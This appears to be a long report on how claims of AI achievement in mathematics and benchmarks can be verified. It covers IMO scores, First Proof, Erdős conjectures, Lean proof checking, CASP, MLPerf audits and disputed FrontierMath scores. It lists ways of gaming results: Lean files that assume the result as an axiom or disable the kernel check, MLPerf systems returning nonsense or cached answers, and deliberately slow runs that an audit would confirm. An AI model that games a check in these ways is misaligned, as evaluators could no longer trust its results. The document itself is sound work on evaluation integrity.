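Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, suggest how large the effect can be. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, ran it and four other public models on the 2025 problems. Riehl reports that none produced a completely correct solution, though vEnhance recalls that one model solved Problem 3 consistently. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a scaffold that put the same model through repeated rounds of checking. A verifier looked for errors and unjustified steps,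 and the system accepted a solution only after it had passed five final checks. Neurohive reports that the model solved five of the six problems with this scaffold. The two tests had different graders, so part of the gap may come from the marking. Even so, readers can learn little about a model from a score of 35 unless the developer also describes the scaffold and the budget.

Better grading would not remove this uncertainty. Harmonic, a start-up, published Lean proofs for five of the 2025 problems, and a proof that Lean accepts leaves very little room for marking errors. But in the archived forum thread *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a participant, Joseph Myers, asked whether the system had received the problems "in easy mode, with the answer included". Problem 1, for example, asks for all possible values of a number k. A student has to find the values and then prove that they are right, whereas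 a system that receives the values only has to write the proof, and Lean would accept the same proof in either case.

The 2025 problems were also poorly suited to distinguishing between strong models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings. Chen rated five of the problems medium or easier and the sixth "brutal", a rating he has given only two other olympiad problems since 2000. A score of 35 therefore places a model somewhere in the wide range between medium and brutal. Forty-five students tied on 35 that year. The two companies' identical scores are weak evidence that their models were equally good.

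### Two perfect scores in 2026

After the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies each claimed full marks, Huawei for its system Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The volunteer grader warned in *IMO 2025* that the exam varies a great deal from year to year, so the move from 35 points to 42 is at best a rough measure of a year's progress.

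Xiaohongshu described stricter rules than anyone had reported in 2025. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and the companies had to submit their solutions within a set time. No human could intervene during testing. Xiaohongshu said it then sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

If enforced, these rules would deal with much of what was unknown the year before. A ban on intervention would rule out hints on particular problems, and it ought to rule out employees choosing among proofs. A deadline leaves less time for human help and makes the company commit to one set of proofs before it learns the official marks. It doesn't limit computing power, since a company with enough machines can run thousands of attempts in parallel within the same few hours. Releasing the problems after the exam protects the students' contest, but it means other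 people's solutions may already be online while the models work.

However, the description comes from one of the entrants. The Straits Times doesn't say who enforced the rules or whether anyone watched the models run. The IMO's 2026 regulations set terms for deputy leaders to try the exam without counting as participants, but contain nothing about AI. By contrast, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate contest, published entry requirements, procedures and evaluation methods for its 2026 AI track in *Rules & Format*.

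The IMO's organisers are not known to have confirmed either perfect score, whereas in 2025 Google could at least quote Dolinar. Xiaohongshu's reference to the IMO's "official judging process" and Huawei's claim for Celia are both the companies' own accounts. Some coverage did not make this clear. For example, the journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, presents Xiaohongshu's score as an established fact.

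The number of companies that took part is also unclear. The Jury approves the scores of all the students, including those who solve nothing, but an AI company can see its score before deciding whether to announce it. Two perfect scores would be more impressive if only two companies had entered than if twenty had.

### Outsiders test models that anyone can use

Other people soon ran publicly available models on the same problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. The Straits Times repeats his claim without saying who marked the proofs.

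Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives much more detail. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran eight models inside its own product. Two other AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked each proof from zero to seven without being told which model had written it, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements. The graders had a rubric and reference solutions. No olympiad coordinator took part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 42, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 41, came from the same companies as the two main graders. Hiding the names reduces the risk of favouritism, though a grader might still recognise a familiar style.

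Cline's headline result depends heavily on the marking. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 30, one point above the cut-off for gold. It earned 21 points from full marks on three problems and nine from partial credit on the others (four, three and two). A slightly stricter grader could have taken away two of those nine points, which would have put the score below the cut-off. Luong's objection about the official marking scheme is therefore much stronger here than it was against OpenAI, which claimed no partial credit.

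The scores are also higher because Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem. It also fixed faults in its software after seeing the first results. The 12 cents in the title covers only the best run, so a user would have to spend more to get a score chosen from several attempts. Cline discloses all of this, so readers can allow for it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the one model in both tests, scored 42 according to Das and 35 according to Cline, which gave it four points for Problem 2 and three for Problem 6. The difference might come from the scaffold, the number of attempts, the graders or luck. Reading Das's proofs alongside Cline's would show whether the graders were the cause.

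AI graders are a weaker authority on a proof than the olympiad's coordinators, but Cline's test provides better evidence of where the proofs came from than any of the companies' claims. Cline published a record of what each model wrote, and anyone can pay for access to most of these models and repeat the test. Cline reports that other groups have already reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score with different settings. These results make the claims from Huawei and Xiaohongshu more believable, since AI could clearly earn full marks by July 2026, but they are not evidence about Celia or dots-note-3.0. Chen reports that Xiaohongshu has promised to release its model "in the near future"; it was still a test version at the time of the contest. Outsiders could then run it, but the solutions to the problems have been public since July, and the released checkpoint may differ from the one that produced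 the proofs.

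## Research proofs from unreleased models: First Proof and the Erdős problems

During 2026, AI companies published proofs of research results, including some that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Many of these proofs came from models that nobody outside the company could run. Experts or proof-checking software can establish that such a proof is correct, but to find out whether the model produced it unaided, mathematicians have had to change how they set and run the tests.

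### Ten questions with encrypted answers

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), most were lemmas, minor results needed on the way to a larger one, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians posted the answers online in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the internet.

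The encryption kept the answers from the models and their users. It also made it hard for the authors to change an answer after seeing the submissions, because the encrypted files were already public. The design therefore gives good but imperfect support to one of the five premises behind a claim about a model, that the model had not been exposed to the solutions before. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed, and that an archived copy of an author's website contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1.

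Readers had to rely on the participants for the other four premises. The authors asked participants to "ideally" share a complete transcript but did not require one, and nobody could have checked that a transcript was complete. They also set no grading scheme and said the questions were not yet a benchmark. A week is also long enough for people to do the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in that time.

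The authors also tried the questions on publicly available models. According to Scientific American, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted

OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight on 13 February, just as the official answers came out. Google DeepMind could not get internal permission to publish in time, so it emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system, a research agent that uses the Gemini 3 Deep Think model.

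| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | An internal model, still in training | Aletheia, run on two different base models |
| Problems it claims to have solved | 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| Withdrawn or disputed | Problem 2 withdrawn | Problem 8 accepted by five of seven experts |
| Human input, by the company's account | Suggestions to retry promising strategies; requests to expand proofs after expert feedback | None while the system worked |
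| Selection | For some problems, staff chose the best of a few attempts | Staff chose between two agents' answers |
| Published record | All ten attempts, with examples that simulate the prompts | Raw prompts and outputs |

OpenAI first claimed six solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listing problem 2 among those with a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI had decided that its proof of problem 2 was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

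OpenAI was open about its methods, but they weaken the claim that the model solved the problems by itself. Telling a model to retry a fruitful strategy requires a person to judge which strategies are fruitful, and asking it to expand a step may show it where its proof is weak. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says that the model solved problems 9 and 10 at first, and at least three more as its training continued. The five proofs therefore came from several checkpoints, none of which is known to have solved all five problems. These doubts matter most for problems 4, 5 and 6, because public models had already solved problems 9 and 10 in the organisers' tests.

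Google DeepMind's account is stronger. Its staff pasted in the questions unchanged, then used a second prompt, fixed in advance, to have a model check each answer and write it up. Aletheia also gave no answer to four of the problems, so the experts had four fewer doubtful proofs to read.

Selection still raised the score. One version of Aletheia solved four problems and the other solved five, counting the disputed problem 8, but the team reached six by submitting the better answer to each problem. Feng and colleagues admit that they used their own expertise to choose, and they call selection by experts "a potentially huge performance advantage". They also say that their study doesn't represent all of Google's efforts on First Proof, so readers can't tell how many other attempts Google made.

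The organisers did not grade either company's submission. Google DeepMind chose the experts who assessed Aletheia's proofs, and some of them had ties to Google. On problem 8, the experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with sketchy steps counts as publishable after minor revisions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later gave the same totals as the companies, with five apparently correct proofs for OpenAI and six for Aletheia, one of them disputed.

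### What a correct proof leaves unknown

Unlike a FrontierMath answer, a proof contains the argument for its conclusion, so the developer can publish it and any competent reader can check it without an answer key. This let mathematicians find the flaw in OpenAI's proof for problem 2 within days, without access to the model. However, experts take much longer to mark a proof than a number, and they may disagree about how much detail a proof needs.

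Readers can learn little more about how a result was produced from a full proof than from a bare answer. Feng and colleagues consider a case in which an AI system writes a proof, a human reviewer asks about a technical point, and the system then makes the argument rigorous. They think the proof might still count as the system's own work if the transcript is public and the reviewer contributed no mathematical ideas. But they point out that knowing which point to ask about takes expertise. Someone who saw only the final proof would not know that the exchange had happened.

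It can also be hard to tell how much a proof draws on the work of earlier mathematicians. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the person who wrote problem 10 recalls that two AI systems solved it with a published technique that was not in the official solution, and that neither cited a source.

OpenAI has made a larger mistake of this kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, on a website. GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature that Bloom had not known about. A referee who checked only whether the solutions were correct would have passed them.

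### The organisers run the tests themselves

First Proof changed its rules for the second batch of questions in June, and the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was the only way to be sure about prompts and human involvement. Three academic teams gave the organisers their scaffolds, and OpenAI supplied a prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers ran each system on ten new questions, using servers they controlled, with a 24-hour limit and no further human input. They also published the code, the logs and the referees' reports.

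Thirty experts refereed the 39 proofs, with two or three reading each one. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. In their comparison of the two batches, Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June. Some trust was still necessary because the commercial models ran on their developers' computers. To cheat, however, a company would have had to interfere with its own public service.

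The new arrangement also made technical failures public. Software faults corrupted parts of the run by Princeton's system, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold from a team led by ETH Zurich, returned nothing for problem 6 because of a technical fault. A developer running its own test could have started again without telling anyone. The organisers retried problem 6 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and disclosed that they had done so.

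For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against reading this as a 70% score for any one system, because the count combines the successes of all four. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven.

First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses the money to create problems and to give the referees modest research funding, and none of it goes to the editors. The referees' anonymous marking partly protects against favouritism towards a donor.

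Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that the stricter rules admitted only systems that used publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. First Proof now had a convincing way to test public models, but it no longer offered a check on unreleased ones.

First Proof (2026) published the third batch on 14 October, keeping the main rules and adding a penalty for wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and no submission scoring zero. The penalty discourages systems from submitting confident but worthless proofs. Anthropic entered Claude Opus 5.5 with a set of instructions called Siege. The model withheld answers to five problems and solved three of the other five.

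ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine problems in a run that cost $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. The improvement since June is harder to measure because both the problems and the scoring had changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Experts can't referee proofs as fast as AI systems now produce them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web counts 722 in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems among the results. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

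To use Lean, someone first translates the claim into a formal statement, with a precise definition for each term. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and readers don't have to trust the model, the company or a referee on that point.

A grader who receives a Lean file still has to guard against tricks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list several: a file can assume the result as an extra axiom, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. They use a program, Comparator, that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof.

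None of this shows that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. One of the other three concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has more than one technical meaning. The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading is still open. Lean can't determine which reading was intended, so a mathematician has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

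Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics, and the numbers are not alarming for so many manuscripts after four days. But they can't yet serve as an error rate, because few people could have read much of the material by then.

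A Lean proof also doesn't show how it was found. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with what it calls "reasoning traces", which Leech and colleagues describe as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the model worked without mathematical help.

OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, a figure companies often leave out. The 372 results therefore amount to a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only the full solutions count. OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Leech and colleagues report that each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents as it had before. That seems right for most of the results, but a few could have taken far more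 than the average.

### Two solved conjectures or five

Terence Tao, who had called for controlled tests after the 2025 olympiad, complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI published in September 2026, is partly a response. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his website, looking for the most interesting and difficult. No solutions were known, so none could have been in a model's training data. Each conjecture had a formal statement in Lean before the test began. Bloom had chosen the statements from an existing library or reviewed new ones, so the developer had no part in deciding what counted as a solution.

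Epoch AI ran the test itself, including on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, without internet access or human guidance. An attempt ended when the model resolved the conjecture, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software tracked the budget using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. After correction, Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost between $545 and $572 each. Astra also resolved a third conjecture in this run, but Epoch AI did not count it because its corrected cost was $405. The correction is imperfect because the software overstated Astra's remaining budget during the run, and Astra might have worked differently with accurate figures. Still, Epoch AI could find and explain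 the error because it had the complete records.

Epoch AI then made many more attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Across all the attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Conjecture, by its number on Bloom's website | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
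| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official result of two out of 68 measures how often Astra succeeds in one attempt on a fixed budget, which allows a fair comparison with other models that take the same test. The total of five counts the conjectures Astra resolved when given more attempts. That total matters to mathematicians, who will welcome a proof whatever it cost, but five out of 68 is not a 7% success rate, because Epoch AI tried some conjectures more often than others and with different budgets.

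In this case the difference comes largely from the budget. Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 in every attempt, always for less than $300, so another official run would probably resolve the same two. It never resolved any of the other three for less than $300. Epoch AI also retried 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures with more money, but none of the 172 attempts succeeded.

If OpenAI had done this work privately and published five Lean proofs, Comparator would have accepted all five, but readers would not have known about the 172 failures or that Astra could reliably repeat only two of its successes. Epoch AI still had to take OpenAI's word for the checkpoint. Adamczewski and Bloom don't say who paid for the computing, which would be useful to know because OpenAI had funded the original FrontierMath.

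### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to set rules for what people disclose when they use AI. A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. More than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used. It also asks them to credit the earlier work that a result depends on and to take responsibility for the result's correctness, even when a machine wrote the argument.

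The declaration criticises people who announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper or the information other scientists need to evaluate the claim. It calls for mathematical results to keep going through peer review. It makes less direct demands of companies, saying that collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees should be free to speak openly about company policy. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so companies can ignore the declaration.

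Google DeepMind's report on First Proof came out before the declaration but met much of its disclosure standard, since it included the raw prompts and outputs. It gave the amount of computation only as a multiple of the amount used for an earlier solution. OpenAI's October release came four months after the declaration and included prompts for only ten results.

The declaration doesn't explicitly ask anyone to report failed attempts or to say how they chose the proof they published. Readers might get a hint of this from a section on computing resources, but only if it covered the whole project rather than just the successful run. To judge what a model can do, readers would also need the number of problems it tried, the number of attempts at each and the total cost, which Epoch AI reported for the Erdős conjectures.

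## Protein prediction and hardware benchmarks: two working systems for grading submitted results

AI companies can ignore the Leiden Declaration and still announce their results. CASP and MLPerf have more leverage, because an entrant that breaks their rules can lose its official score. CASP has graded predictions of protein structures since 1994, and MLPerf compares hardware and software for machine learning. In both, entrants run their own systems and submit the results, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

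### How CASP scores a prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines how the protein works. Laboratories can find the shape by experiment, for example with X-rays, but this may take years. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests how well computer methods predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

The contest takes place every two years and depends on the gap between solving a structure and publishing it. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. In CASP's *Call for targets*, the organisers ask laboratories to block public access to any structural information. The Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit structures, can also delay a structure's release, currently by eight weeks. The organisers then publish the proteins' sequences. According to CASP's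 *Questions and Answers*, expert groups in the 2026 round usually had two weeks to respond, while fully automatic servers had 72 hours. A team could submit up to five predictions for each structure.

Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, they don't know which team they are scoring. CASP (2026) bars assessors from entering the part of the contest they judge. A team that doesn't describe its methods isn't recognised by the assessors or given a talk at the conference. The organisers publish all the predictions and their scores, so by submitting, a team accepts that its results will be published. At the maths olympiad, by contrast, an AI company could see its score before deciding whether to announce it.

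The main score is the global distance test (GDT). *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If those percentages were 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score would be about 84. Assessors can add other measures, but a fixed formula leaves them little room to favour anyone.

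### AlphaFold 2 and the suspicion of cheating

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers scores above 90 comparable to experimental results. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2's median was 87, which was 25 points above the next best predictions. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quotes Moult as saying that "in some sense the problem is solved" and reports that AlphaFold 2 outperformed around 100 other teams.

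The result was so good that the organisers worried DeepMind might have cheated. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist and CASP judge, therefore tested AlphaFold 2 on a membrane protein from an archaeon, a kind of single-celled organism. His team had tried for ten years to find the protein's structure but couldn't make sense of their X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, they fitted a structure to the data within half an hour, and Lupas said DeepMind "could not possibly have cheated on this".

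Lupas's test was convincing because there was no solution to steal, yet he had data that would expose a wrong prediction. Secret human help is also unlikely, since his own specialists had failed for a decade. A single protein can't rule out that other structures leaked, but a team whose system could solve this one had little need to cheat on the rest. Other experimenters ran similar tests. According to STFC, a British research council, crystallographers examined every group's predictions, including DeepMind's, to see how useful they were for solving structures.

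The score did not show how much DeepMind's staff had contributed. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* notes that AlphaFold 2 entered as a human group, not as an automatic server. CASP therefore measured what the team and its system could do together in the time allowed. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives that time as typically three weeks. Later use by other people has largely settled the question. Like every entrant, DeepMind had agreed to reveal enough about its method for others to re-create it, and CASP now refers people who need a structure to a public tool based on AlphaFold 2.

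The experimental structures that serve as CASP's answer key can also be wrong. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* examines targets from CASP's 2020 round for which researchers had magnetic resonance data. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's predictions fitted the data at least as well as the official structures did. In one of these cases, researchers used the prediction to reanalyse the data and produce a revised structure. An entrant loses marks when its answer is more accurate than the key, as probably happened on FrontierMath before Epoch AI corrected its problems.

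DeepMind now has ties to CASP. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, sits on the contest's scientific advisory board. In a forum post relaying a report by the news outlet STAT, boboviz (2025) says that DeepMind promised a one-time gift to support CASP for about 12 months. A sponsor would struggle to influence a score that comes from a formula and a structure measured elsewhere. It could more easily influence which kinds of protein CASP tests, but the 2026 categories don't appear to favour DeepMind, because the organisers chose areas where deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, still does poorly, such as the binding of antibodies to their targets.

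### How MLPerf checks a company's own test

MLPerf measures how fast a computer system can train a machine-learning model or run a trained one. The industry association MLCommons administers it. Companies test their own systems and submit the results with their code and logs.

In the closed division, everyone uses the same data and a model equivalent to MLPerf's reference version. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) requires the implementation to be mathematically identical to the reference and to use the same training method. Differences in the results should come from the hardware and the software that drives it. In the open division, companies may change or retrain the model if they document the changes. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open results are generally not comparable even with each other. The choice between the two divisions resembles the choice between a standard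 harness and one built by the model's provider.

In the inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a trained model, a program called LoadGen sends the questions, times the responses and writes the logs. Companies may not modify it, and it can check whether anyone has altered its code. They must also run compliance tests, each of which looks for a particular way of cheating:

- During a speed test, LoadGen normally doesn't record the answers, so a system could gain time by returning nonsense. A compliance test records a random sample and compares it with the answers from a separate accuracy test.
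- A system could store its answers and reuse them when a question comes up again. Another test compares its speed on repeated questions with its speed on unique ones.
- LoadGen picks questions using a fixed random seed, a number that determines the sequence. A company could tune its system to that sequence, so a third test changes the seed and measures the speed again.

If a test finds a possible problem, the company has to explain it to a review committee made up largely of its competitors. MLCommons requires each company to review at least one other submission. An objection must cite the lines of code at issue and the rule they break. The committee tries to reach "grudging consensus". If it can't, it votes, and each company that submitted results gets one vote. Companies may vote on objections to their own submissions, because MLCommons relies on a balance of interests rather than trying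 to exclude conflicts of interest.

Competitors make good reviewers in some ways, because they understand the technology and want to find mistakes. They may also object unfairly, so the committee can waive errors that affect performance by less than 2%. A dubious practice shared by most of the companies would be a harder problem, because those companies would have little reason to object to it.

If the committee upholds an objection, the company can correct its code. If the correction isn't good enough, the committee can have the result moved to the open division or withdrawn. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* reports that in the first inference round, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released only 166. Some systems had missed the required accuracy or speed, and some companies had misread the rules. Automatic checks caught many of the issues, so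 only about three engineers had to go through the submissions. Under the current rules, MLCommons keeps the committee's deliberations confidential, so readers can't learn which companies' results failed.

### Audits and the word "verified"

An auditor may also repeat the test. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) sets out the procedure. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and connects to the company's system remotely. If that isn't possible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the submission, chooses which tests to repeat, and looks for results within about 2% of the originals.

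Jiang also suggests a check for stored answers. The auditor asks the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system that runs the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, the system is probably not computing them.

The rules for phones and laptops are stricter. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) requires an independent audit of every result. The auditors build the company's version of the test app, install it on a factory-reset device and accept the result if their own is within 5% of the submitted one. After publication, outsiders can attempt a similar check because MLCommons releases the code. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for repeating the chipmaker AMD's results.

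MLCommons also controls how companies describe their scores, because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs the benchmark without submitting its results for review to put "unverified" next to each score. Comparisons must mention any difference in division or version. A company that breaks these rules has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can ban it from future rounds.

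Companies can still choose which results to show. They may enter only the tests that suit them, and MLPerf gives no overall score. They also see a summary of everyone's results soon after the deadline, and they can withdraw their own until shortly before publication, which comes more than two weeks later. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results of the April 2026 inference round only partly comparable because the three chipmakers had used different configurations, models and scenarios.

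### Which premises the safeguards secure

The table applies the five premises behind a claim about a model to both programmes.

| Premise | CASP | MLPerf, closed division |
|---|---|---|
| The named system produced the answers | Teams describe their methods, but the assessors don't run the systems | Reviewers read the code; auditors check and rerun the system |
| Nobody helped it | Expert groups may help; automatic servers enter separately | LoadGen conducts the inference tests, and a person could hardly help a chip to run faster |
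| Every attempt counts | Teams submit at most five predictions before the structure is public, and cannot hide bad scores | Weak, because companies choose their tests and can withdraw results |
| The system had not met the questions | Structures are still secret | The data are public, but the rules forbid retraining for inference and tuning to the test data |
| The stated conditions are accurate | Deadlines limit the time; the rest depends on the teams' descriptions | Published code, logs, competitors' reviews and audits |

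CASP's deadline limits selection but doesn't eliminate it. A team can generate thousands of predictions in two weeks and submit the five it likes best, but it has to choose them without knowing the answer. MLPerf's deadline limits selection less because companies can still withdraw a result after seeing their rivals' results.

### What would carry over to language models

CASP gets its questions with little extra work, because laboratories solve structures for their own purposes and only have to keep them secret for a while. Even so, the organisers planned just 50 to 100 targets for 2026, depending on what laboratories could offer. Few of the tasks that people give language models produce a similar supply of definite, unpublished answers. First Proof had to take its questions from its authors' own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline. For a task such as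 advising a customer, no experiment will later reveal the right answer. Lupas's challenge is easier to imitate where people can check a solution that they couldn't find themselves, as Epoch AI did with the unsolved Erdős conjectures.

MLPerf can use public questions because its closed division holds the model fixed and measures speed. A language-model benchmark can't hold the model fixed, because it measures the model itself.

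Review by competitors would be harder still to copy. In MLPerf's closed division, companies mostly show one another how they run a model that everyone already has, whereas the developer of an unreleased language model would have to show its rivals the model itself. Jiang's audits don't solve this either, because they cover only systems already available to buy or rent. But a neutral auditor could borrow the method, with the developer keeping the model on its own machines and sharing its screen while the auditor chose the questions and dictated the commands. This would make human help much harder to hide, though the auditor would still need evidence of which checkpoint was answering.

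MLPerf's rule for unreleased hardware may be more useful. A company can submit a system that is not yet on sale as a "preview", but must resubmit it once customers can get it, normally within a round or two, and do at least as well. Otherwise MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. The owner of a language-model benchmark could likewise label a score provisional until an outsider had tested the released model on fresh questions, and withdraw the score if the model did much worse. This would give developers a reason not to test a stronger checkpoint than the one they sell. The score of a model that was never released would remain unconfirmed, but readers would see that it was provisional.

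Entrants in both programmes want high scores, and neither programme tries to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability, so the safeguards are mainly meant to catch scores that are too high. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* describes its own reference software as poorly optimised and leaves it to competing companies to make their systems fast. If a company deliberately ran its system slowly, the logs would be genuine, and an auditor who used the same settings would get the same slow result.

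In a test for dangerous abilities, an audit of that kind would also confirm a low score even if a weak scaffold caused it. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), which covers scientific computing, does push scores up by letting companies rerun their training during the review with settings borrowed from other entrants. The equivalent in a safety test would be for outsiders to try better prompts, tools and budgets on the developer's model, which they can't do if they have only the answers.

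## Two scores for one model: o3 on FrontierMath and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

An auditor who repeats a company's test with the same settings should get roughly the same result, but outsiders who choose their own settings may get a very different score for what looks like the same model. OpenAI reported that o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI later measured about 10%. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra has scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference between the Astra scores is easier to explain, because the same organisation ran both tests and published its settings. The Astra scores also suggest a possible cause of the o3 gap that Epoch AI did not list.

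### Four possible causes of the o3 gap

OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test on o3 without Epoch AI and demonstrated the model in December 2024. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own findings two days later (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). In Epoch AI's test, the released model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap was wider for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI claimed 32%, and Epoch AI measured 11%.

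Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, used more computing power for each answer, or tested the models on different problems. A fourth possible reason is that the o3 in the demonstration was not the version OpenAI released.

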